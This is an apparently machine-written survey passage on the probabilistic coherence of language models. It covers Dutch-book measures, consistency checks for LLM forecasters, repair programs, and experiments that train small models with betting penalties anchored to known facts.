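### Asking all fourteen questions at once

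When the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore give coherent answers when it gives them all together. Asking about only an event and its complement in the same query also reduced incoherence, but by less. Pairing largely unrelated events increased incoherence.

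The researchers tried the complete list only for one stock on one day, and the list grows quickly with more days or stocks. With four bins a day, a forecast for $h$ days has $4^h$ possible outcomes, and any combination of them is an event someone could ask about.

| Days | Possible outcomes | Events the researchers asked about | All events that are neither impossible nor certain |
|---|---|---|---|
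| 1 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 | 65,534 |
| 3 | 64 | 122 | about $1.8\times10^{19}$ |
| 4 | 256 | 248 | about $1.2\times10^{77}$ |

A model could avoid listing every event by giving a probability for each outcome and adding these to get the probability of any event. But that takes 256 probabilities for four days and more than a million for ten. If the model treated the days as independent, it would need only four probabilities per day and its answers would be coherent, but they could not reflect the tendency of volatile days to come in runs.

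Checking the answers also takes more computation, because the computation needed for the linear program grows with the number of outcomes, as Andrews notes. Helly's theorem no longer guarantees that checking groups of four answers is enough, since for $h$ days its guarantee requires checking groups of up to $4^h$ answers.

Joint questioning also depends on knowing in advance what people will ask. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to submit complete lists of events. They instead suggest training models to reason through related events before answering a single question.

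More reasoning by itself may not make models more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, under which an event's probability equals the average of its probabilities in each possible state of the world, weighted by how likely each state is. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when a different wording led a model to reason longer about the same question, its answers were no more or less coherent. All seven passed a simpler check, that the probabilities of the states add up to one, with a median error of at most 0.02.

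### Models built to give probabilities

Some newer systems return probabilities instead of text so that software can act on them directly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one of these systems, TypeSafe's Jev, on 160 items that each had exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked Jev separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

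The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by only 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Jev overestimated the probability of each label by about 0.047, while its answers to the negated questions were nearly right on average, so this error enters the sum for a statement and its negation once and the sum for the three labels three times. In betting terms, the average gap is worth 0.032 per unit staked on a statement and its negation, and 0.047 per unit staked on the three labels.

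Asking Jev all ten questions about an item in one request made no difference, and its average error on negations stayed at 0.064. Joint questions therefore do not always produce the improvement that Andrews and Sarkar found. The improvement may depend on whether a model can use one answer while working out another, but TypeSafe has not published how Jev works.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Its average error on negations was 0.293 when they used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and 0.122 when they asked it to state a probability. The first method made the model reject both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases, while the second more often made it accept both. The measured incoherence therefore depends partly on how the tester obtains the probabilities.

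Some ways of measuring confidence can hide incoherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave a Qwen model two-step questions, such as where a certain book's author was born. Telling the model who the author is leaves only the second step, so its confidence should not fall. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it fell on 31 per cent of questions. When the model stated its own confidence, it fell on only 4.9 per cent, but only because the model was almost always nearly certain.

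Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to estimate the probabilities of statements from the internal states of 12 models. For each pair of statements, they estimated the probability of each one and of the first given the second. These estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. Small errors within pairs can still accumulate across larger groups of statements. Dragonevskiy found that small models were nearly coherent within one question format, but their answers across formats and negations allowed guaranteed profits of up to 0.15.

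Larger models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One test used chains such as "a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model did better than chance on 81 per cent of these chains, while the largest one tested, with 12 billion parameters, did so on only 40 per cent. The larger models more often gave the specific fact a higher probability than the general one that follows from it.

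### Broad categories and their parts

The conflict between two return bins and their combined range also appears when models sort text into categories. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) had Jev and a similar open model, Laya, classify 2,500 questions and requests, once among broad categories and once among all the specific labels within them. The probabilities in each answer added up to one, apart from rounding, but the two answers often disagreed.

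One input was the question of how far the service line is from the net in tennis. Jev gave the category "numeric" a probability of 0.71, but its probabilities for the specific numeric labels added up to 0.83. Laya gave the category 0.97 and the specific labels a total of 0.003, because it had classified the question as one about sport. Across three datasets, an average of 22 to 35 per cent of Jev's probability would have to move between categories to make its two answers agree, compared with 42 to 69 per cent of Laya's.

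Some of this disagreement may come from ambiguous categories. Jev correctly labelled a request for help with an electricity bill as "pay bill", but put it in the broad category "utility" instead of "banking", where bill payments belong in the dataset. In the stock experiment, the bins had exact numerical limits, so the models had less room to interpret the same event in two ways.

Software can make the two levels agree by multiplying each category's probability by the probabilities of the labels within it. Joy found that choosing labels by these products cut Jev's accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and raised Laya's by 6 to 21 points. Jev was better at choosing specific labels directly, so forcing them to match its broad categories carried its category errors into the labels.

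## A forecaster repaired one consistency check at a time

Forcing some of a model's answers to agree can damage others, as Joy found when matching Jev's specific labels to its broad categories. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues looked for such side effects in forecasts of world events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They defined ten consistency checks, wrote a program that repairs a forecaster's answers to satisfy a chosen check, and tested the repaired forecaster on all ten.

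### Ten checks

| Check | Required relation |
|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A)+P(\neg A)=1$ |
| Paraphrase | $P(A)=P(A')$ if $A'$ rewords $A$ |
| Consequence | $P(A)\le P(B)$ if $A$ entails $B$ |
| And | $\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0)\le P(A\wedge B)\le\min(P(A),P(B))$ |
| Or | $\max(P(A),P(B))\le P(A\vee B)\le\min(1,\,P(A)+P(B))$ |
| And-or | $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\vee B)+P(A\wedge B)$ |
| But | $P(A\vee B)=P(A)+P(\neg A\wedge B)$ |
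| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\wedge B)$ |
| Double conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A\wedge B)=P(A\wedge B\wedge C)$ |
| Expected evidence | $P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid\neg B)\,(1-P(B))$ |

Nine of the ten checks involve at most two basic statements, so they can miss the same faults as any pairwise test. In the three-event example, the agent's answers about any two events fit a distribution. If it takes its other answers about those two events from the same distribution, it passes these nine checks. The tenth check is the double conditional. The agent gives "A and B" probability 0, so if it also gives "A and B and C" probability 0, both sides of the equation are zero and it passes. The agent can therefore pass all ten checks on A, B and C and still be open to the six-bet Dutch book.

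Paleka and colleagues took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and had GPT-4o write the related questions. The forecasters, all built on 2024 models, answered each question separately. Even o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half the pairs.

### Betting against a moving price

Guaranteed profit is calculated with the agent's prices held fixed, so the bettor's total stake must be capped. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a logarithmic market maker, which raises its price as a bettor buys and lowers it as the bettor sells. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from $p$ to $q$ earns $\log q-\log p$ if the statement is true and $\log(1-q)-\log(1-p)$ if it is false. Each further purchase earns less, so the possible profit is limited even without a cap on the stake.

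The size of a violation is the most that a bettor can be sure of earning by choosing the new prices:

$$V=\max_{q}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_{i}\left[w_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+(1-w_i)\log\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}\right].$$

Here $w_i$ has the same meaning as in the formula for guaranteed profit. If a forecaster gives a statement probability $p$ and its negation probability $r$, the formula becomes

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,r}\right).$$

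For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, this is $-2\log(\sqrt{0.2}+\sqrt{0.3})$, or about 0.0102. The bettor earns that amount however the question resolves by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair just fails. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.0082 and pass. Gaps of up to 0.09 near even odds therefore pass the check, and they can add up along a chain of questions.

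Guaranteed profit and $V$ can rank faults differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a statement 0.89 and its negation 0.01, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.6. Both totals differ from 1 by 0.10, and the guaranteed profit per unit of stake is 0.05 in both cases. But $V$ is 0.057 for the first and 0.010 for the second, because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. $V$ also shrinks faster than the guaranteed profit as the gap narrows. Replacing 0.6 with 0.51 divides the guaranteed profit by ten and $V$ by about a hundred.

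### How the repair works

The calculation of $V$ also produces a consistent set of probabilities, namely the prices the bettor would choose. The repair program, ArbitrageForecaster, uses these to answer a question in four steps:

1. It generates the related questions that the chosen check needs, such as a paraphrase or a negation.
2. It asks the base model for a probability for each question separately.
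3. It replaces these probabilities with the bettor's prices, which satisfy the check.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question and discards the others.

For paraphrases, the third step averages the probabilities after converting them to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The result can still fail the check. In Paleka and colleagues' example, a model gives a statement probability 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program answers the original question by averaging 0.5 and 0.6, which gives about 0.55. To answer the paraphrase, it generates the next paraphrase and averages 0.6 and 0.7, which gives about 0.65. The gap between the two answers is as wide as before, and the violation rises slightly, from 0.0102 to 0.0107.

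Running the program on its own repaired answers can narrow the gap. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to every later paraphrase too. The answers then develop as follows, where depth is the number of rounds of repair:

| Depth | Statement | First paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

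Each round adds a more distant paraphrase. At depth 4, the model's own answer to the original question has a weight of only 1/16, and with further rounds both answers approach 0.7. They converge only because the model's answers to the later paraphrases do. If the log-odds instead rose by the same amount with every rewording, the gap between the two answers' log-odds would not shrink, however many rounds were run.

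Negation should be easier to repair, because negating a statement twice gives back roughly the original. The program therefore uses nearly the same pair of questions whether it has to answer the original question or its negation.

The number of model calls grows quickly with depth. For paraphrases, each round doubles the number of queries, so depth 4 takes 16, although a program that stored its answers would need only five. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls per question at depth 1 and $49^4$, or about 5.8 million, at depth 4. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, this would cost 2 cents per question at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4. They therefore tested only negation, paraphrase, the two together, and expected evidence.

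The repairs do not change the model's weights. The results are still relevant to training, because a consistency reward would favour answers like the repaired ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of repeated repairs. The evidence is only indirect, however, because training might spread a correction to other questions in ways that repair at the time of answering cannot.

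### Gains on one check, losses on others

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average violation on the questions from news articles, before and after four rounds of each kind of repair. The last row gives the Brier score, where lower is also better.

| Check | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
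| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
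| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the check it targeted. For negation, the average violation fell from 0.036 to 0.012 after one round, 0.007 after two and 0.004 after three. The share of failed negation pairs fell from 43 to 9 per cent over four rounds. Repairing negation and paraphrase together improved both.

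Repairing negation doubled the average violation on the "but" and conditional checks and increased it almost sixfold on the "and" check, so the average over all ten checks rose by half. Repairing expected evidence, however, lowered the average violation on every check. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing one check does not reliably improve the others.

The paper doesn't explain why repairing negation did so much harm, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model gives A probability 0.5 and B 0.4, and gives their negations 0.5 and 0.6. It gives "A and B" 0.3, which passes the "and" check, but gives "not both A and B" only 0.4. Repairing negation leaves A and B unchanged and raises "A and B" to 0.445. This satisfies the negation check but makes "A and B" more probable than B.

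### Why consistency is a risky target

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across forecasters, the average violation over all ten checks had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The correlations were strongest for the conditional check, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

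These figures compare different models, and stronger models are often both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, also correlated positively with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38). The correlations therefore don't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate. The repairs were a direct test of this. Four rounds of negation repair removed almost nine tenths of the negation violation but worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.201. Paraphrase repair improved the score to 0.175, perhaps because averaging over several wordings cancels some random error.

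A repair always improves the total logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, over the whole group of questions, because the bettor's sure profit is also a gain in that score. When the program changes 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55, the total score for the statement and its negation improves whichever is true. But the program returns only the statement's probability. If the statement is true, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 made the returned answer less accurate, while the larger improvement was in the negation's probability, which the program discarded.

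Even a repair that covers several kinds of relation at once has this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a test on 1,587 questions, each with a group of related ones. The researchers moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest set that satisfied every listed relation in the group. This removed all the violations but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8 per cent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answer is 45 per cent for both, which makes the first forecast worse if 40 per cent was right.

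Training on the checks would add another risk, because a model could learn to pass several of them by answering 0.5 to every question. Paleka and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the checks it expects the model to fail. Dragonevskiy later tried similar training with a bettor.

### Consistency from training on outcomes

Training for accuracy could improve consistency indirectly. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability that the evidence supports, and probabilities based on the same evidence are consistent with each other. A perfect forecaster would therefore be coherent even if nobody had checked its answers against each other.

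*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) provides some evidence of this effect. Chandak, Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended on what happened and on the model's stated confidence, and did not compare the model's answers across related questions.

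The researchers then applied the ten checks to questions that resolve by 2028, from a set that Paleka and colleagues had published. Over all ten checks, the average violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or 15 per cent. It fell on nine of them, by 75 per cent on the "and" check and 67 per cent on the consequence check, but by only 3 per cent on the double conditional. A second measure, which compares each inconsistency with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by sampling, improved by only 4 per cent and got worse on three checks. Chandak and colleagues report larger improvements of 44 and 19 per cent in their main text, but their detailed results support only the smaller figures.

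Negation was the exception on the first measure, where its average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A violation of 0.043 is roughly equivalent to giving a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.70, and 0.063 to giving them 0.5 and 0.74. Chandak and colleagues don't explain the increase. It may have happened because most of the training questions asked for a name or a place, which gave the model little practice with statements and their negations.

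More recent models also have trouble with negation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares the two simplest checks, negation and paraphrase, in simulations where language models play people with opinions. The probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false should add up to one. In every model tested, the sum was off by more than the model's answers varied between paraphrases. The errors were concentrated in a minority of cases. When the models were given evidence about the claim, 215 of 288 pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model added up to exactly one. The evidence reduced the average error for these two models but increased it for a Gemma model.

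The GPT-5.1 experiment also separates training on outcomes from training on consistency. Besides the simple repair, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to revise the forecasts after reading all the questions in a group and GPT-5.1's reasoning about each. One version was penalized for inconsistent answers, and another was trained only on outcomes and a penalty for moving too far from the original forecasts.

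| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum-to-one rules | Change in violations of ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a consistency penalty | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without it | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

The sum-to-one rules cover negations and sets of exclusive outcomes, and the ordering rules cover cases where one event entails another. The consistency penalty removed many more violations than outcome training alone, but the difference in accuracy between the two trained versions was small enough to be due to chance. Outcome training alone removed between a third and a half of the violations, about as many as averaging ten forecasts did. Some of the improvement that Chandak and colleagues found may likewise come from steadier answers rather than from better modeling of how the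 questions relate.

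## Small language models trained against two-bet Dutch books

A Dutch book can be used to train a model as well as test it. In experiments published in September 2026, Dragonevskiy penalized small language models by the profit that a bettor limited to two bets could guarantee against their answers. The statements came from templates, and were about either real capitals, mountains and rivers or fictional entities. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

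### The two penalties

Dragonevskiy began by measuring four existing models and planned to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were below 0.05, but a model can satisfy most of the relations in that test with confident answers that carry no information. A bettor could still guarantee larger profits by combining a statement with its negation, or by trading the same statement in two question formats, one asking in Russian for "yes" or "no" and the other in English for "true" or "false". A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was almost coherent about capitals, but bets on its comparisons of mountains and rivers had median guaranteed profits of 0.43 and 0.48.

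The training penalties target these two faults. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's probabilities in the two formats, they are

$$\frac{|P(A)+P(\neg A)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|P_1(A)-P_2(A)|}{2}.$$

Each penalty is the largest profit per unit of stake that a bettor can guarantee. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 in Russian and 0.4 in English, the bettor buys a ticket for 40 cents, sells one for 70 cents and keeps 30 cents on a total stake of $2, or 0.15 per unit. During training, the model also learned to answer questions about real facts. A control version learned from the same material without the penalties.

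The test questions used statements that did not appear in training but came from the same templates. Dragonevskiy also held out some facts, some reasoning questions, and all relations among three statements from training.

The model's probabilities came from its predictions for the first word, or part of a word, of its answer. In one early run, this method reversed the model's answers because a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true". A filter for invalid answers missed the error, but comparing the formats exposed it.

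### A prediction about larger groups

Dragonevskiy predicted from the ladder theorem that a model trained on groups of size $k$ would become coherent on new examples of those patterns, but not on patterns of size $k+1$. The training experiments test this prediction.

Transitivity is one test of whether training with $k=2$ produces global coherence. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C" and 0.1 to "A is higher than C". If it gives the negations 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and answers identically in both formats, both penalties are zero. A bettor can still profit by trading three \$1 tickets with the model, selling it the first two for \$1.80 in total and buying the third for 10 cents. The bettor takes in \$1.70 and has a net payout of at most \$1, which guarantees a profit of at least 70 cents.

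The penalties don't directly remove this fault, but the ladder theorem doesn't imply that it will remain after training. The theorem describes which bettors can exploit a given set of answers. Training changes weights that affect many answers at once, so correcting the pairs could make the triples more or less coherent, and which happens is an empirical question.

The penalties would also permit a loop of 25 mountains in which the model is certain that each is higher than the next and that the last is higher than the first. Dragonevskiy tested coherence only on groups of up to three statements, so the experiments give no direct evidence about long loops.

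### Coherent answers without information

The penalties alone made the models' answers coherent, but not reliably useful. Over four runs, the median guaranteed profit on new statements and their negations averaged 0.003, compared with 0.237 before training and 0.331 after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on new facts was 79 per cent, against 86 per cent for the control, and accuracy on questions that required transitive reasoning was 70 per cent, against 95 per cent for the control.

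These averages combine very different runs. One run was as accurate as the control and far more coherent, while two answered the reasoning questions at chance level. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse in two ways, either by giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but no longer tracked the truth. For example, a model incurs no penalty if it is certain that K2 is higher than Everest and equally certain in both formats that the negation is false.

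Any two probabilities that sum to one satisfy the negation check. If a model starts with 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation, the nearest such pair is 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.5 and 0.5 would also reduce the penalty to zero, as would 0 and 1. Dragonevskiy proves that moving to the nearest answers that pass a check always improves the total Brier score, whether the statements turn out true or false. In this example, the sum of the two squared errors falls by 0.02 in either case. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will stop at the nearest answers.

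Moving to the nearest answers without training also had mixed results, raising the original model's accuracy on statements and their negations from 53 to 61 per cent but lowering its accuracy across formats from 50 to 47 per cent. Accuracy here depends only on which side of 0.5 an answer falls, so it can fall even when the total Brier score improves.

The same two problems had appeared in earlier work on models' internal states. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained small classifiers to decide whether statements were true without showing them the correct answers. The classifiers had to give "yes" and "no" probabilities that summed to one. Answering 0.5 to everything would satisfy this, so Burns and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the smaller probability, which pushed the answers towards 0 and 1.

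That removes only the first way to collapse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a classifier can minimize the combined penalty by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance, and many of the classifiers identified the random word perfectly.

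Correct answers can restore the connection to truth, but a model's existing knowledge may also help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another by a pretrained model. The consistency rules prevent the search from giving every example the same label, which prediction alone would favour. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way, without human labels, performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart.

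### Anchoring the model to known facts

To remedy this, Dragonevskiy added a penalty of $\mu(p-t)^2$ for statements known to be true or false. Here $p$ is the model's probability, the target $t$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and $\mu$ was 0.5. A statement's negation had the opposite target. Statements about fictional entities had no target, since 0.5 can be an honest answer when the model has no information about them.

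With this anchor, and with the weight on the betting penalties reduced from 1 to 0.3, ten runs gave the following averages:

| Measure on new questions | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Betting penalties and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median guaranteed profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, mean guaranteed profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean guaranteed profit | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
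| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on transitive reasoning | 73% | 94% | 91% |

A negation profit of 0.237 means the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differs from one by 0.474, and the anchored training reduced that to 0.003. Agreement across formats improved less, and a statement's probabilities in Russian and English still differed by 0.082 on average.

Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and a ninth narrowly missed it. The weaker betting penalty doesn't explain the improvement, because four anchored runs with the original penalty weight averaged 95 per cent on the reasoning questions. However, these experiments also saved a version of the model every 200 steps and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. This selection could have discarded collapsed versions, so the anchor may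 not explain all of the improvement.

An ablation that kept the anchor but removed the betting penalties separates some of their effects. The anchor alone reduced the negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, which makes sense because it trains statements and their negations towards opposite values. Adding the betting penalties reduced it further, to 0.0015. Across formats, the anchor alone gave 0.137, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the full method's improvement across formats came from the betting penalties.

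The fall in transitivity profit goes against the ladder prediction. Dragonevskiy suggests that coherence spreads through shared vocabulary, so that training on pairs of statements about "higher than" also helps with triples that use those words. However, the improvement over the original model was small. The gap between the stated probabilities and what transitivity requires fell from about 0.011 to 0.0045.

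The anchor could also have caused the change in transitivity. True statements about heights always satisfy transitivity, and without the anchor, the betting penalties left the profit at 0.006, slightly above the original 0.004. The published ablation results don't include transitivity, so we can't tell from them whether the anchor caused the change.

Conjunctions are a second test, with more room for improvement. Without the anchor, training with the penalties left their mean guaranteed profit almost unchanged, at 0.069 compared with 0.070 before, so the model still missed a required relation by at least 0.14 on average. Dragonevskiy takes this as support for the ladder prediction and gives no conjunction figure for the anchored runs. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the profit to 0.118. The profit from transitivity changed similarly in that experiment, rising from 0.004 to 0.020 with ordinary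 fine-tuning but only to 0.006 with the penalties. For both patterns, training on pairs seems to have kept fine-tuning from making the triples worse, without repairing the faults already there.

### Other models and wordings

The results partly carried over to Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a different family. Over six runs, the median negation profit fell from 0.086 to almost exactly zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, because a minority of pairs remained far from coherent. Qwen's figure of 0.0015 is also a median, so Qwen could have a similar minority. Phi's mean profit across formats fell by about half, from 0.125 to 0.061, and its accuracy on facts was higher than the control's.

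Dragonevskiy also tested Phi on a new Russian wording of negation, "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that". The median profit was 0.0052, higher than on the familiar wording but far below the control's 0.126. The model had therefore learned something more general than one fixed phrase, but a single new template is weak evidence about how it would handle ordinary text.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the method removed the median negation profit and reduced the profit across formats from 0.059 to 0.030. One of the four runs collapsed to 51 per cent accuracy on facts. Halving the weight on the betting penalties prevented this in two further runs, and strengthening the anchor prevented it in another two.

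Low profit at this scale is not always a good sign. Before this training, the 7B model was nearly certain about almost every type of statement, with at least about 90% of its answers as extreme as roughly 0.95 or 0.05. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the model's apparent coherence is the same empty certainty as in the second kind of collapse. SmolLM3, a 3B model from another family, was much more confident about real things than fictional ones, as one would hope.

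*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used a similar combination of penalties to train a 35-billion-parameter model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. Without access to GPT-5.1's reasoning, the model still reduced violations by about four fifths, but its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on that reasoning. The model read each group of related questions together, so the experiment doesn't show whether its answers would become coherent if it read each question separately.

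### A bettor that has to find its own bets

The penalties described so far required a list of statements known to be related. In another experiment on the 1.5B model, Dragonevskiy replaced the formulas with a small neural network that divided its stake among eight two-ticket bets. Four were genuine and four were decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. That pair can never guarantee a profit because the two can be true or false in any combination.

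The network received the prices and simple features of the text, such as shared words and signs of negation, but no information about which bets were valid. The share of its stakes placed on valid bets rose from about 50 to 75 per cent. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained with the exact penalties and was 84 per cent accurate on facts. Its accuracy on reasoning questions averaged only 74 per cent and varied widely between runs.

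This is a first step towards Andrews's suggestion of a second model that proposes problems. But choosing among eight prepared bets is much easier than finding related statements in free text, and a bettor looking for a loop of 25 statements would have to assemble them all itself.

*Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) describes an older method that searched more widely for inconsistencies. It trained classifiers that judge whether one sentence entails another. To find sets of sentences on which the classifier broke a logical rule, the method edited sentences by replacing words or by deleting or inserting phrases, and used a language model to screen out implausible results. One rule was transitivity. If "the girl plays with a red ball" entails "the girl plays with a ball", and that entails "the girl plays", then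 the first sentence must entail the last. Training on these sets greatly reduced violations and improved accuracy on adversarial test sets by up to 79.6 per cent in relative terms, but did not always help on standard tests.

The transitivity penalty was the amount by which the smaller of the first two entailment probabilities exceeded the third. This is stricter than coherence requires. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 would receive a penalty of 0.1, although coherence requires only that the third be at least 0.2. Searching for violations of a rule therefore helps with coherence only as far as the rule matches the laws of probability.

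### Why the same question gets different answers

Dragonevskiy also offers a theoretical reason why models disagree with themselves across formats. Suppose two authors contribute equal amounts of text to a model's training data. One always asserts A and the other always denies it. The first author uses style 1 with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and style 2 otherwise, while the second has the opposite habit. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give

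$$P(A\mid\text{style 1})=\frac{1+\rho}{2},\qquad P(A\mid\text{style 2})=\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 in style 1 and 0.2 in style 2. It is coherent within each style, because it gives "not A" 0.2 in style 1 and 0.8 in style 2. But a bettor can buy a ticket on A for 20 cents in style 2 and sell one for 80 cents in style 1, keeping 60 cents whatever happens. The guaranteed profit is $\rho/2$ per unit of stake (Dragonevskiy gives it as $\rho$, without dividing by the two tickets). A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this profit, because the model's predictions are already perfect.

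One objection is that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about which author is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice between Russian and English is not evidence of whether one mountain is higher than another. The probabilities need to match only across formats that the model's developers treat as equivalent.

The theorem shows that next-token training can leave this kind of incoherence, but if style is unrelated to the authors' opinions, $\rho$ is zero and the gap disappears. Dragonevskiy also claims that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. That is too strong, because a model trained to give true answers in both formats would also agree with itself wherever it had learned the truth. In practice, ordinary fine-tuning on facts did not reduce Qwen's incoherence, and the profit across formats rose from 0.097 to 0.116.

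A pairwise check can find this fault only if the pair spans both contexts. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that the probabilities models stated in separate conversations often broke basic rules, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

Consistency training across contexts can carry over to new cases of the same kind. In the Self-CTRL experiments, Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The model could imitate many coins whose biases it could not state correctly. They then rewarded the model when its stated biases agreed with its flips for 40 of the coins. On ten held-out coins, $R^2$, a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Directly teaching the model the true biases of the 40 coins gave an $R^2$ of 0.62.

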